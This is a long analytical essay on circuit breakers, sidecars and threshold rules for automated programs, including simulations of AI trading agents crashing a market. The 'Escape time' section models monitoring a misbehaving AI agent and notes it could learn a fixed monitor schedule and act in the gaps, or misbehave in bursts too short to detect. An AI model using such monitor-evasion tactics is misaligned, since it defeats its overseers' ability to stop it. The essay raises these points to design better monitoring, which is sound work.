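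The remedy closest to an automatic threshold is for the supervisor to commit in advance to acting on the price alone. With a well-designed commitment, consistent prices exist even when the supervisor knows little. But the supervisor then has to act against its own aims over a range of conditions at least as wide as the effect of its help, which is $2 in this example.

There is some evidence that real prices behave this way. Bond and colleagues cite DeYoung and co-authors, who found that the price of weaker banks' debt rose after an unexpectedly poor examination rating, presumably because investors expected supervisors to step in. Bond and colleagues also cite two studies in which debt prices were only weakly related to risk when government support was more likely.

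*Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) shows that speculators may have less reason to trade on what they know if the government will act on a market price. The government then learns less from the market, even if it can work out what traders expect it to do.

### Policy that follows forecasts

Private forecasts of inflation have the same weakness as market prices. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, considered a central bank that uses such forecasts to keep inflation on target. Suppose forecasters see a shock coming that would raise inflation from 2% to 4%, and the bank learns about shocks only from their forecasts. If they predict 4%, the bank raises interest rates and the forecast proves wrong. If they predict 2% because they expect the bank to act, the bank sees no reason to act, so inflation rises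 to 4% and that forecast is wrong too.

A less strict policy leaves some of the signal in the forecast. Suppose the bank's response lowers inflation by one point for each point the forecast is above 2%. The forecast then settles at 3% and comes true. If the bank responds nine times as strongly, the forecast settles at 2.2%. Inflation stays closer to target, but a 0.1-point forecast error now causes the bank to move inflation by 0.9 points.

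Bernanke and Woodford found that strict targeting of private forecasts typically has no consistent outcome, and that policies close to it are likely to work badly. They concluded that forecasts may contain useful information, but that a central bank ultimately needs its own explicit model of the economy. Bond and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about bank supervisors.

These results assume that forecasters fully understand the economy and the policy. In a model by Orphanides and Williams, people instead learn as they go, and their inflation expectations do give the central bank information it would otherwise lack. That makes forecasts more useful as an index, although forecasters who learn about the policy will still factor it into their forecasts.

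Two years before he became Fed chair, Ben Bernanke returned to the subject in *What policymakers can learn from asset prices* (2004), calling market prices a potentially valuable source of timely information. But he also warned that policymakers who worry too much about meeting market expectations end up in a "hall of mirrors" (quoted in a Cleveland Fed speech, 2020), trying to learn from the market while the market is trying to learn from them.

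### Bonds that convert when a share price falls

Contingent convertible bonds, or CoCos, are loans to a bank that turn into shares when an index crosses a threshold. The bank then owes less, at a time when it would struggle to raise money by selling new shares. Many economists have proposed using the bank's share price as the index because book capital is slow to reflect the bank's condition. But conversion changes the value of existing shares, so the circularity problem returns.

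The direction of the change depends on how many new shares the bondholders receive. The old shares gain value if the number is small, because their holders escape a debt cheaply, and lose value if it is large. Sundaresan and Wang (2015) argued in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* that a single consistent share price exists only if nobody expects conversion to transfer value in either direction. Otherwise there may be several consistent prices or none. Avoiding such transfers would rule out one of the main attractions of the bonds, which is that a painful conversion could punish a bank's managers for taking excessive risks.

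Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019), in *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, found an error in the proof. The condition has to hold only at the moment of conversion, not at all times before it. If trading is continuous and the value of the bank's assets moves at random, a single price can therefore exist, at least in theory, even when conversion hurts shareholders. The correction does not extend this result to bonds whose conversion benefits shareholders.

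Every contingent convertible bond that banks had issued by 2018 used book capital as its trigger, so market data could not show how market-price triggers would work. *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers* (Davis, Korenok and Prescott, 2013) tested them in the laboratory with 424 students in 34 sessions.

In each session, ten students traded an asset in 110-second rounds. Its basic value changed every round and was between $2 and $8. Six traders received that value for each unit they held at the end, and four received 60 cents less, which gave everyone a reason to trade. Nobody knew which group they were in. Conversion was the right decision when the basic value was below $5, and it either raised or lowered the asset's value by $2.

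In sessions with a fixed trigger, conversion happened automatically if the round's median price was below $5. In other sessions, three more students acted as regulators. They saw the median price but not the basic value, and earned money for deciding correctly. One regulator's decision, picked at random, took effect.

When conversion was impossible, prices were on average only 14 to 28 cents away from the basic value. With conversion possible, they became much less accurate. If the basic value was between $4.40 and $4.99 and conversion would add $2, the average pricing error under the fixed trigger rose by $1.41. The rates of wrong decisions were also high near the trigger:

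| Who decides | Effect of conversion | Wrong decisions, value $4.40–4.99 | Wrong decisions, value $5.00–5.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | Adds $2 | 58% | about 8% |
| Regulator | Adds $2 | 34% | 50% |
| Fixed trigger | Takes $2 | 0% | 67% |
| Regulator | Takes $2 | at least 7% | 45% |

The fixed trigger's errors match the theory. When conversion would add value, traders who expected it pushed the price above $5, which prevented it. Fear of a conversion that would reduce value often pushed the price of a sound asset below $5 and triggered the conversion.

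A regulator should have been able to avoid the second error. If the basic value is $6 and traders expect to lose $2, the price is $4, whereas an asset with a basic value of $4 would trade at $2. A regulator who worked this out would not convert at a price of $4. The students apparently used a simple cutoff near $5, and they made mistakes over a wider range of values than the fixed trigger did.

Davis and colleagues then let traders buy and sell tickets that paid $1 if the regulator converted, much like the bets in Bond and colleagues' model. The tickets made prices more accurate, but they did not reduce errors where the decision was hardest. For values between $5.00 and $5.59, where conversion was wrong, the average ticket price was 52 cents when conversion added value and 62 cents when it reduced value. The traders did not know what the regulator would do, so their bets helped little.

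A second experiment, by Davis and Prescott (2017), gave regulators a 50% chance of seeing the true value. Traders tended to act as if regulators always saw it, which misled the regulators who did not. When conversion added value, the resulting mistakes outweighed the benefit of the extra information, and the fixed trigger did better overall. Across the two experiments, fixed triggers generally made fewer errors than regulators when conversion added value and more when it reduced value.

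For automated policy, this suggests using a fixed threshold to halt an amplifying program and involving human judgment before halting a dampening one. Halting the wheat-buying program moves the index back toward normal, as a value-adding conversion does, while halting the selling program moves it further away. But the evidence comes from students trading in very simple markets, with a single check at the end of each round. Pennacchi and Tchistyi's result suggests that self-fulfilling conversions may be rarer when trading is continuous. Both mechanisms also worked quite well when the basic value was far from the trigger.

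The experiments did not include bondholders who might push the share price down to force a conversion. In earlier laboratory markets that Davis and colleagues cite, even a sizable group of manipulators found it hard to move prices as they wanted. But those manipulators had less to gain than an investor with a large holding of real bonds might.

### Price level or volatility

A rule that uses a market price can respond to the size of the price change or to the price's volatility. The earlier wheat examples show that these two measures detect different failures.

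In the slow spiral, the 8% limit stopped the program on the fourth day, although the gap had never changed by more than 1.4 points in a day. A limit of 2 points on the daily change would not have stopped it until the seventh day, when the gap was 14.3%.

By contrast, the gap swung back and forth in the program that overcorrected because its figures arrived a day late. The volatility rule would have stopped this program on the second day, when the gap moved by 5.8 points, whereas the gap would not have risen above 8% until the tenth day.

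The choice of index also affects how traders behave before a halt. Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2024), in *Price dynamics with circuit breakers*, modelled a market in which investors constantly estimate the chance of a halt and trade accordingly. When the trigger was a price level, their expectations made the price more volatile as it neared that level and drew it closer, a pattern known as the magnet effect. Making the halt depend on volatility instead reduced the extra volatility. This result comes from a model, and Lera and colleagues describe it as a first step toward a sturdier design.

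Rules that react to sudden moves can also be triggered by ordinary responses to news. Some exchanges use dynamic circuit breakers, which compare the price with a very recent one instead of the previous day's close. Winkelmann and Yao (2025), in *The Impact of Dynamic Circuit Breakers on Efficient Pricing and Price Discovery*, studied halts that began immediately after the release of economic data. Prices should jump at such moments because traders have important new information. The halts made standard estimates of the news's effect on prices unreliable, so an agency with a similar rule could struggle to tell afterwards whether a sudden move was dangerous or just a response to news.

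## Setting the threshold, the tiers and the speed of response

A false halt is a restriction triggered when there was no danger it could avert, such as one that interrupts an ordinary response to news. Raising the threshold makes false halts rarer but lets more real dangers through. An agency can estimate both effects before it sets the threshold.

Suppose the index changes each day by a random amount that follows a normal distribution. A rule that trips whenever the change is larger than three standard deviations, up or down, trips on 0.27% of days, or about 0.7 of the 250 trading days in a year. Suppose also that a dangerous day comes once every two years and adds four standard deviations to whatever the index would have done anyway. Four possible thresholds then compare as follows:

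| Threshold, in standard deviations | False halts per year | Dangerous days missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.4 | 2% |
| 2.5 | 3.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 16% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 50% |

The best threshold depends on how much harm a missed danger does compared with a false halt. If a missed danger does as much harm as 100 false halts, 2.5 is the best of the four thresholds. If it does only as much harm as ten, 3 is best. As with the choice between one alarm and two, the rule should trip more easily for the wheat-buying program than for the selling program.

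When danger is rare, even a sensible threshold produces mostly false halts. With the threshold set at three standard deviations, this rule catches a real danger about once every 2.5 years and halts needlessly about once every 1.5 years, so roughly six in ten halts are false. An operator who sees that record might well think the rule is broken, though it is working as designed.

The normal distribution also underestimates how often the rule would trigger. It predicts a daily move of at least four standard deviations once in 63 years, but stock markets have such days far more often. An agency with a long record of its index would get a better estimate by counting how often the index crossed each candidate threshold.

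### Fixed and scaled thresholds

These figures hold only while volatility stays the same. If volatility doubles and the threshold does not move, a threshold that was three standard deviations is now only 1.5, and the rule trips on about 33 days a year instead of 0.7.

South Korea's sidecar rule suspends program trading, in which computers send orders for many shares at once, for five minutes after stock-index futures move 5% from the previous day's close. Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, dates the current rules to 2001 and reports that the sidecar had tripped 49 times on the main Kospi market by 23 September 2026. The country's circuit breaker, which halts all trading after an 8% fall, had tripped only six times before 2026, but Herald Business (2026) reported the fifth halt of that year.

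Those halts may have been justified, because a turbulent year also contains more real danger, but a restriction meant for emergencies had become routine.

The alternative is to scale the threshold to recent volatility, for example by setting it at three times the standard deviation of the past 60 days. If volatility suddenly doubles, this rule trips about twice in the next 60 days, compared with about eight times for a fixed threshold. Once the calmer days before the change have dropped out of the calculation, the scaled rule returns to its usual 0.7 halts a year.

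A scaled threshold can miss a gradual increase in daily swings because it is set relative to recent ones. If swings grow by 0.5% a day, they will be three and a half times as large within a year, but the scaled rule will have tripped only two or three times. A fixed threshold would by then be tripping on almost four days in ten. This matters most when the automated program is causing the swings, because the program's own damage then raises the threshold.

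A threshold tied to recent prices has the same problem. Under the US rule for single stocks, described in the official investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, trades must stay within a band around the stock's average price over the past five minutes. For many large companies the band is 5% on either side. A stock that loses 1% every minute is only about 2.5% below that average, so it never leaves the band, although it would lose 45% of its value in an hour.

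How often the exchange or agency recalculates the threshold also matters. The New York Stock Exchange used to set its market-wide trigger once a quarter, at 10% of the Dow Jones index's average over the previous month, converted into points. The recalculation in October 1998 lowered the trigger from 900 points to 800, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *NYSE Adjusts Circuit Breaker*. In October 2008 the trigger was 1,100 points. By 10 October the Dow had fallen to 8,451, so the threshold had loosened during the crash to a drop of 13%. US exchanges now recalculate the levels every day from the previous close.

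Fixed and scaled thresholds can compensate for each other's weaknesses. *Circuit Breakers*, a survey of international exchanges, found that only one type of halt, the volatility interruption, used moving price limits, and that exchanges mostly combined these with fixed limits. An agency could add a fixed ceiling to its scaled threshold, set at six times the normal standard deviation. If volatility doubled, the ceiling would add few false halts. In the slow crisis above, the scaled threshold would rise above the ceiling after about eight months, and the ceiling would then trigger halts first.

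### Gaming the threshold

A fixed threshold that everyone knows also encourages gaming. A grain merchant who profits from the wheat agency's purchases has good reason to keep the price gap just below the threshold, at 7.9%.

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes that AI companies should have to add safeguards as their internal systems become more capable. Mehta expects fixed thresholds to encourage strategic behaviour around them. Moving thresholds would make it harder for a company to time its releases. Mehta would base the normal requirements on measurements over the past few weeks to few quarters. Controls could tighten at once after a warning sign, such as a model crossing a declared level on a test of dangerous capabilities.

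The argument is plausible, but Mehta offers no experiment to support it, and moving thresholds can also be manipulated. A trader who can make the price swing in a quiet week can raise a volatility-based threshold before the week that matters. Basing the threshold on a longer period makes this more expensive, but the threshold then adapts more slowly to genuine changes in volatility.

The proposals for AI agents favour keeping thresholds secret, but few exchanges do this. In the *Circuit Breakers* survey, 92% of exchanges published their thresholds in full. Three gave only general information, to stop traders from triggering halts deliberately.

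### Tiers

A mild restriction does less harm when it is a mistake, so it can start at a lower level than a severe one. This is the case for tiers. Stock exchanges in the United States and South Korea both have three, which they measure as a fall from the previous day's close:

| | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Index | S&P 500 | Kospi |
| First tier | 7%: 15-minute halt | 8%: 20-minute halt, then a 10-minute auction |
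| Second tier | 13%: 15-minute halt | 15%: 20-minute halt, then a 10-minute auction |
| Third tier | 20%: market closes for the day | 20%: market closes for the day |
| How long the fall must last | No minimum | One minute |
| When the first two tiers are off | From 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close | Last 40 minutes of trading |

Until 2013, the US levels were higher, at falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow, according to the SEC, the US securities regulator.

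In the Korean auction, the exchange collects orders for ten minutes and then matches them all at one price. Korea Exchange's *Circuit Breakers in stock market* explains the late-day exemption as leaving time to set the closing price. The third tier has no such exemption because it closes the market.

The Korean sidecar is a milder tier below these three because it stops only program orders. On 28 July 2026 the Kospi opened 5.26% down and sidecars followed in early trading, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The index kept falling, and the exchange halted all trading that morning after the loss had exceeded 8% for more than a minute.

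Korea also has a rule to keep tiers from tripping in quick succession. Each tier can trip only once a day, and the second can trip only if the index is at least 1% below its level when the first tripped. Suppose bad news takes the Kospi straight from a 7% loss to a 14.8% loss, tripping the first tier. Without the 1% condition, a further fall of 0.2 percentage points after trading resumed could trip the second, but the condition requires the loss to reach about 15.7%. Wide spacing between tiers serves the same purpose. Korea's first two tiers are seven percentage points apart, while those in China's 2016 rule, at 5% and 7%, were only two apart.

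All of the market-wide tiers are complete halts, and the higher ones differ only in how long they last. A public agency has more freedom because it can reduce its own program's orders by any amount. Mehta prefers gradual, predictable escalation because a company facing a sudden cutoff may race to get past it or hide how close it is.

However, a gradual limit can leave the price stuck after it stops a spiral. Suppose the wheat agency runs its buying program at full size up to a gap of 4%, then reduces its orders steadily to zero at 8%. In the spiral from the first example, the program's full purchases add 70% of today's gap to tomorrow's, while other traders close half of it. Under the gradual limit, the gap goes from 4% to 4.8% and then to 5.1%, where it stays because the reduced program adds as much to the gap as the other traders remove. The agency therefore also needs a full halt, for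 instance one that trips when the gap has been above 4% for two weeks.

### Requiring the condition to last

The one-minute condition in the Korean rules was still in force on 23 November 2026, when the exchange activated a sidecar for the second trading day in a row, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). The US single-stock rule has a shorter wait, pausing trading in a stock for five minutes after it has stayed at the edge of its band for 15 seconds.

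Such a wait filters out crossings caused by errors, such as a mistaken order or a faulty reading. Suppose the wheat agency's price feed is badly wrong on one evening in a hundred. A rule that trips on a single reading would cause two or three false halts a year from these errors alone. If the rule needs two bad evenings in a row and the errors are independent, they would cause a false halt once in 40 years. The wait does not prevent a false halt when the feed stays broken for a week.

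It also does not show why the index moved. Im points out that the sidecar rule does not reliably distinguish a real risk of disruption from a brief imbalance after one large program trade, and such an imbalance can easily last a minute.

Delay does more harm when the index is moving faster. In the wheat spiral, the gap grows by a fifth each day, so waiting one more evening for confirmation lets it rise from 8.3% to almost 10%.

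### Escape time

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) gives a general condition for when a monitored system can be stopped in time. Nagaraj and Lee are Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity. In their model, an AI agent may start to misbehave unnoticed, which causes a measure of its risk to drift steadily toward a limit. Monitors take noisy readings at regular intervals, and a controller steps in once the evidence is strong enough.

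The time available is the escape time:

escape time = margin / drift

The margin is the distance between the normal level of the index and the limit, and the drift is how far the index moves toward the limit per unit of time. A halt works only if

detection delay + reaction delay < escape time

The reaction delay is the time between the decision to step in and the moment it takes effect. Nagaraj and Lee's formula for the average detection delay is

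detection delay = d/2 + d · ln(1/a) / D

Here d is the time between readings and a is the tolerated rate of false alarms. D is the average amount of evidence of a real problem that one reading provides, so it is small when the readings are noisy. The d/2 term appears because a problem starts, on average, halfway between two readings.

Their example is a trading agent whose borrowing rises slowly toward a limit. The margin is 2 and the drift is 0.1 per second, so the escape time is 20 seconds. The monitor takes a reading every 0.1 seconds, D is 0.2 and a is 0.001. Detection then takes about 35 readings, or 3.5 seconds. A reaction delay of 0.05 seconds brings the total to 3.55 seconds, so the agent has used less than a fifth of its margin when the controller stops it.

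If the monitor takes a reading only every 30 seconds, the same 35 readings take more than 17 minutes. Even a perfect monitor that needed only one reading would be too late about a third of the time, because the agent can reach the limit in 20 seconds and the next reading may be up to 30 seconds away. If the monitor still needs 35 readings, the longest interval that satisfies the condition is about 0.57 seconds.

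The total delay has to be well below the escape time. The index moves randomly around its drift, so if the controller acts exactly at the escape time, the agent will already have crossed the limit in more than half of cases.

The formula also shows a trade-off between reducing false halts and detecting problems quickly. In this example, cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth adds about 1.2 seconds to detection. That delay matters little with 20 seconds to spare, but it is too long when the escape time is four seconds.

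Adding monitors that take turns shortens the longest gap between readings. Six monitors that each take a reading every 30 seconds leave a gap of 30 seconds if they are synchronized, but only 5 seconds if evenly staggered. The average detection delay from collecting evidence is the same either way. An agent could learn a fixed schedule and act in the gaps, so Nagaraj and Lee recommend shifting each reading at random within its slot, which at most doubles the gap to 10 seconds.

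If the agent misbehaves in bursts that end before the monitors have gathered enough evidence, the monitors miss every burst, however long the escape time is.

### Applying the speed condition to a spiral

Nagaraj and Lee assume a steady drift, whereas a spiral accelerates. Dividing the margin by today's drift therefore gives an answer that is too optimistic. When the wheat gap is 1% and growing by a fifth each day, today's drift is 0.2 points and the margin to 8% is 7 points, which suggests 35 days. The gap actually passes 8% on the twelfth day. For a gap x that grows by a constant factor f each day, the time to reach a limit L is

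escape time = ln(L/x) / ln(f)

The speed condition also determines how far below the danger level the threshold has to be. Suppose the threshold is 8% and flour mills start to close when the gap reaches 12%. If the gap is just under 8% one evening, the rule does not trip until the next evening, when the gap is 9.6%. If the halt takes another day to come into force, the gap reaches 11.5%, so the threshold is only just low enough. If the rule waited for a second evening above the threshold, the gap would reach 13.8%, so the threshold would have to be below 7% to keep the mills open.

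Asking people before halting a dampening program, as the bank-bond experiments suggested, lengthens the reaction delay in the same way. The wheat agency has days to ask, but an escape time of 20 seconds is too short for a trading program to do so, and its designers have to choose in advance which of the two mistakes they would rather risk.

Nagaraj and Lee describe all their parameters as illustrative. They tested the formulas against simulations of the same model, which checks the mathematics but not the parameter values. They say that measuring escape times in real systems is an open problem. They also assume that the controller removes the drift completely once it acts. A restriction that removes only part of the drift would need to start sooner.

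### Actions that cannot be undone

Some harm does not build up toward a limit at all. A payment goes out or an order executes, and no later halt can bring it back. Nagaraj and Lee model such events as arriving at random at a constant rate h. The chance of at least one during a period of length T is

P = 1 − e^(−hT)

If a program makes an irreversible mistake once in 1,000 days on average, the chance of one within 250 days is 22%. The formula for this chance does not include the monitors, the threshold or how quickly the controller acts, and Nagaraj and Lee conclude that no halt during operation lowers the risk. The only way to reduce it is to lower the rate of these mistakes beforehand by removing the program's ability to take the dangerous action. Halving the rate would cut the chance to 12%.

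The result follows almost directly from an assumption, as Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge. In their model, the controller's interventions do not affect h, and the irreversible step takes no time, so the controller learns of it only once it has happened. This describes a mistake that comes without warning, but it is too pessimistic for a program that shows signs of trouble first. For example, a payment program stopped at noon cannot send a wrong payment at one o'clock. A threshold rule can therefore prevent irreversible mistakes that would come after the first sign of trouble, but not one that is itself the first sign.

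Trading firms already act on this distinction. They set a hard limit on order size at the gateway to the exchange, which rejects any larger order, because a monitor would detect an oversized trade only after it was done. The wheat agency could do the same by having its ordering system enforce a maximum daily tonnage, regardless of the size of the program's orders.

A compulsory delay can also turn an irreversible action into a reversible one. If a payment can be cancelled for a while after the program issues it, the ordinary speed condition applies again, with the cancellation period as the time available. Nagaraj and Lee count such delays as prevention because the agency has to build them in before the program runs. A benefits office that needs six hours to notice a faulty batch of payments and one more to stop it would need a delay of more than seven hours.

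## Choosing which actions to restrict, and whether to slow, stop or reverse them

An exchange can halt all trading in a market or restrict only automated trading. A public agency can usually restrict only its own program, so it has most to learn from rules that halt automated trading while people continue to trade. South Korea has a long record with one such rule, the sidecar.

### Stopping programs while people go on trading

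The sidecar exists because of index arbitrage. A stock-index future is a contract whose value follows a share index, and the two prices normally stay close together. Suppose the index is at 1,000 and heavy selling pushes the future down to 950. A trading program can then buy the future, sell the shares in the index and keep the difference of about 50 points. Its sales push the shares down and its purchases push the future up until the two prices meet. This is dampening action for the future but amplifying action for the shares, because a fall that began in futures spreads to them.

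*Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports that the 5% threshold on the main Kospi market applies to both rises and falls. The five-minute suspension covers only program sell orders after a fall and only program buy orders after a rise. Individual investors' ordinary orders and futures trading continue. On the secondary market, the Kosdaq, futures must move 6% and the share index 3%. A sidecar can start only once a day, and never in the first five or last 40 minutes of trading (DigitalToday, 2026).

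Restricting only one direction is useful because an agency may not know whether its program dampens or amplifies shocks overall, but it usually knows which way a single order pushes the price. When wheat is expensive, buying widens the gap and selling narrows it. A rule that blocked only purchases above the 8% threshold would have stopped the wheat-buying program and left the selling program alone, which was the correct result in both cases. This approach fails for index arbitrage, where the program sells shares in order to buy futures, because blocking the sale also prevents purchases that would have supported the futures price.

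The exchange used the sidecar three times in 2025. Lee reports that by 30 July 2026 the exchange had used it 43 times on the Kospi and 29 times on the Kosdaq. In all of 2008, during the global financial crisis, the Kospi had 26. Of the 49 Kospi sidecars up to 23 August, 25 followed falls and 24 followed rises, according to Edaily's *사이드카가 일상이 된 증시* (2026). Later press reports bring the total to at least 57 by 23 November.

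On some of those days the market kept falling, and on 28 and 29 July the full circuit breaker followed a sidecar. On 6 November the circuit breaker started at 9:03 a.m., three minutes after the opening. It was the tenth of the year, according to The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The exchange cannot use the sidecar that early, and a mild tier that is off at the opening cannot help when bad news arrives overnight.

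Some of the halts after rises look needless. The Korea Times' *KRX activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise* (2026) reports that the Kospi opened 4.55% higher on 10 November after gains on Wall Street and an easing of military tensions in the Middle East. The exchange suspended program buying at 9:06, about as early as the rule permits, but it is hard to see what danger this averted.

Critics, as Lee summarises them, argue that orders and information build up during the suspension and can flood the market when it ends, and that five minutes is too short to change investors' minds. Some also expect traders to rush to trade before the threshold is reached. The first complaint follows from the arbitrage example. If the future is still at 950 after five minutes, there is the same reason for the programs to sell as before, so the sidecar only postpones their sales.

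The exchange replies that the rule's purpose is to stop sudden shocks in futures from passing into shares. *올해만 68번 울렸다"···30년 된 '사이드카' 무용론 확산* (박, 2026) reports that the exchange has rejected abolition for now but would improve the rule if necessary. The trigger was still the same in late November. Shin Se-don, an emeritus professor of economics whom Lee quotes, offers a different defence, arguing that the market had overheated for a long time and some correction was inevitable. If the fall was a justified correction, the sidecar can't be faulted for failing to stop it, but there was also no danger to avert, so the halts were false halts.

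The number of sidecars and circuit breakers is weak evidence of whether sidecars prevent full halts. Sidecars start on bad days, and some bad days will end in a circuit breaker whatever the exchange does to program orders. The Kospi had its 28th sell-side sidecar of the year on 30 October, according to NewsTomato's *코스피 4%대 급락에 매도 사이드카* (2026). The exchange had used the circuit breaker at most nine times by then, so at least 19 of the 28 sidecars did not lead to a full halt, but this does not show that they prevented one. Comparing days when futures fell slightly more than 5% with days when they fell slightly less would give better evidence.

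The United States tried the same approach earlier, introducing a sidecar in 1988 after the crash of October 1987, which many people blamed on program trading. Lee reports that it dropped the sidecar in 1999 after the SEC found that trading halts could undermine price discovery, the process by which trading brings prices into line with the news.

The New York Stock Exchange's Rule 80A, which took effect in 1990, was narrower. Once the Dow had moved 50 points from the previous close, the rule restricted index arbitrage in the direction of the move. After a fall, arbitrage programs could sell a share only if its last price change had been upward, and after a rise, they could buy only if it had been downward. Arbitrage could therefore continue, but only against the latest price change. Because the threshold was fixed in points, it shrank from about 1.7% of the Dow in 1990 to about 0.5% by early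 1999, and ordinary daily moves triggered the rule. The exchange changed the threshold to 2% in 1999 and abolished the rule in 2007.

### Freezing AI trading agents in a simulated market

The programs covered by these rules followed fixed instructions. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested restrictions on agents that use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to make decisions. They first measured how three models trade, then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that traded as those models did.

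The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received 108 market snapshots three times and had to respond to each with an order to buy, sell or hold. A snapshot showed recent prices and a position of 300 shares, which the model had either just bought or already lost 3% on. The price change over the previous five minutes ranged from −6% to +6%. Half of the snapshots also contained an unsourced headline that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

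With the headline, Luna sold in 77% of cases and DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of the position. Without a headline, the three differed from each other. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall when its position was new, but sold in up to a third of cases when the position was losing money. Luna agents could therefore start a crash but not deepen one, while DeepSeek agents could do both.

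The simulated market traded one share, worth $100 throughout, for an hour. Value traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100. This gives a rough formula for how far steady selling lowers the price:

discount in dollars = shares sold per second / 80

A program that sells 120,000 shares in ten minutes sells 200 a second, so by the formula the discount should be about $2.50. In the simulation, the price fell by 2.6%. A second program, modelled on the Flash Crash of 2010, sold 220,000 shares in five minutes, or 733 a second. The formula gives a discount of $9.17, and the simulated price fell by 9.2%.

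Wang and Saxena used up to 800 agents and ran each setting 50 times. Each agent held 300 shares and made one decision every four minutes, at staggered times. Each run with a restriction was paired with an unrestricted run that had the same random price movements and the same shock.

Four hundred agents hold 120,000 shares, as many as the smaller program sold. But after the fake headline, nearly all tried to sell within four minutes instead of ten, and the price fell by about 9.6%. Trading also thinned as volatility rose, so each sale moved the price more. The headline caused a fall of at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and all runs with 300.

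The DeepSeek agents also deepened the crash caused by other people's selling. With 400 of them in the market, the crash grew from 9.2% to 17.3%, and with 800 it reached 23.7%.

Wang and Saxena then tried four restrictions:

- The freeze stops the agents' orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. The threshold is three standard deviations of the price's moves in calm conditions, which in this market is a fall of roughly 20 cents. The freeze does not wait for a language model to respond.
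- The loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of its position, and never lets it hold more than 300 shares.
- The news check lets agents act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.
- The price band copies the US rule for single stocks, with its 5% band around the five-minute average price.

The average deepest falls with 400 DeepSeek agents were as follows:

| | Fake headline | Smaller selling program | Outside crash |
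|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no restriction | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Agents with freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents with loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Agents with news check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Agents with price band | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

The freeze worked against all three shocks because it responds to a fall in price, whatever the cause, and because its threshold was so low that few agents had sold when it started. The loss limit often came too late in the headline shock because the agents sold before they had lost anything. The news check had no effect on the other two shocks, in which no agent was acting on news.

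The price band performed poorly. After the headline, it paused trading in none of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price, as it does for a stock that loses 1% every minute. In the outside crash, the band paused trading twice per run, but the agents still deepened the fall by almost four points.

To be fast, the freeze also has to work without the language model. TradingAgents, a popular published design, took more than four minutes to reach a decision, and by then most of the headline crash would be over. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents, and none described a way to halt without waiting for the model. EU rules already require firms that trade with conventional algorithms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders.

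The low threshold can cause false halts when there is no shock, because the agents' own trades can move the price enough to trip the freeze. In a calm hour, the freeze halted 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. At ten minutes a halt, the Gemini agents could spend 24 minutes of that hour frozen. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations reduced the false halts to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. Together with the loss limit, the freeze at this higher threshold still kept every fall within 1.5 points of what it would have been without agents.

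Wang and Saxena tested whether a freeze traps investors in a share that has lost value. They cut the share's true value by 8%. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. Without restrictions, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, so investors whose agents sold near the bottom did worse than if they had held on.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

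The freeze's success owes a lot to the value traders, who always know what the share is worth, never run out of money and are exempt from the freeze. The freeze therefore stops only the traders who amplify price swings and leaves in place those who dampen them, which is the easy case for any halt. If it had instead stopped the traders buying below $100, it would have deepened the crash. The models also made their decisions without knowing that a freeze was possible.

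The number of agents needed for a crash depends heavily on how the simulation is set up. In the main version, every agent decides once every four minutes. When each agent had its own interval of between one and ten minutes, the headline crashed the market in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% with 600. The simulated stock is also thinly traded, and in a market five times as deep, a crash took about 1,500 agents. That is about 1% of the agent accounts that the US broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, though those 1,500 agents would all have to trade the same stock using the same model.

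Other results are more robust. The agents follow probabilities based on only nine answers for each market condition, but resampling those answers kept the deepened crash between 15.8% and 18.1%, close to the original 17.3%. Wang and Saxena also ran a check in which Luna itself made each agent's decision during the ten minutes after the headline, seeing prices that the agents had already moved. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents, the same as with the measured probabilities. Across 15 versions of the market and the agents, the freeze and the loss limit together kept every fall within 1.1 points of the level without agents. The ranking of the restrictions is therefore more believable than any particular percentage.

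### Slowing the action down

The same experiment suggests that slowing amplifying agents reduces the damage they do. The DeepSeek agents deepened the outside crash to 35.9% when they decided every minute, and to 17.3% when they decided every four minutes. The slower agents gave the value traders more time to absorb the selling, but still did a lot of damage.

Splitting orders had a similar effect. With 200 agents that each sold in one order, the headline crashed the market in about 90% of runs. When each agent split its sale into two orders over four minutes, 13% to 17% of runs crashed, and with four orders none did. But with 400 agents every run crashed, however they split their orders. An agency can therefore make a larger program safe by splitting its orders, but it still needs another restriction if many other programs are likely to trade the same way.

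### Capping the size of the action

A cap limits how much a program can do without stopping it. Suppose the wheat agency limits its daily tonnage so that its purchases can never add more than 3 points to the next day's gap. With the amplifying program from the first example, the gap x then follows

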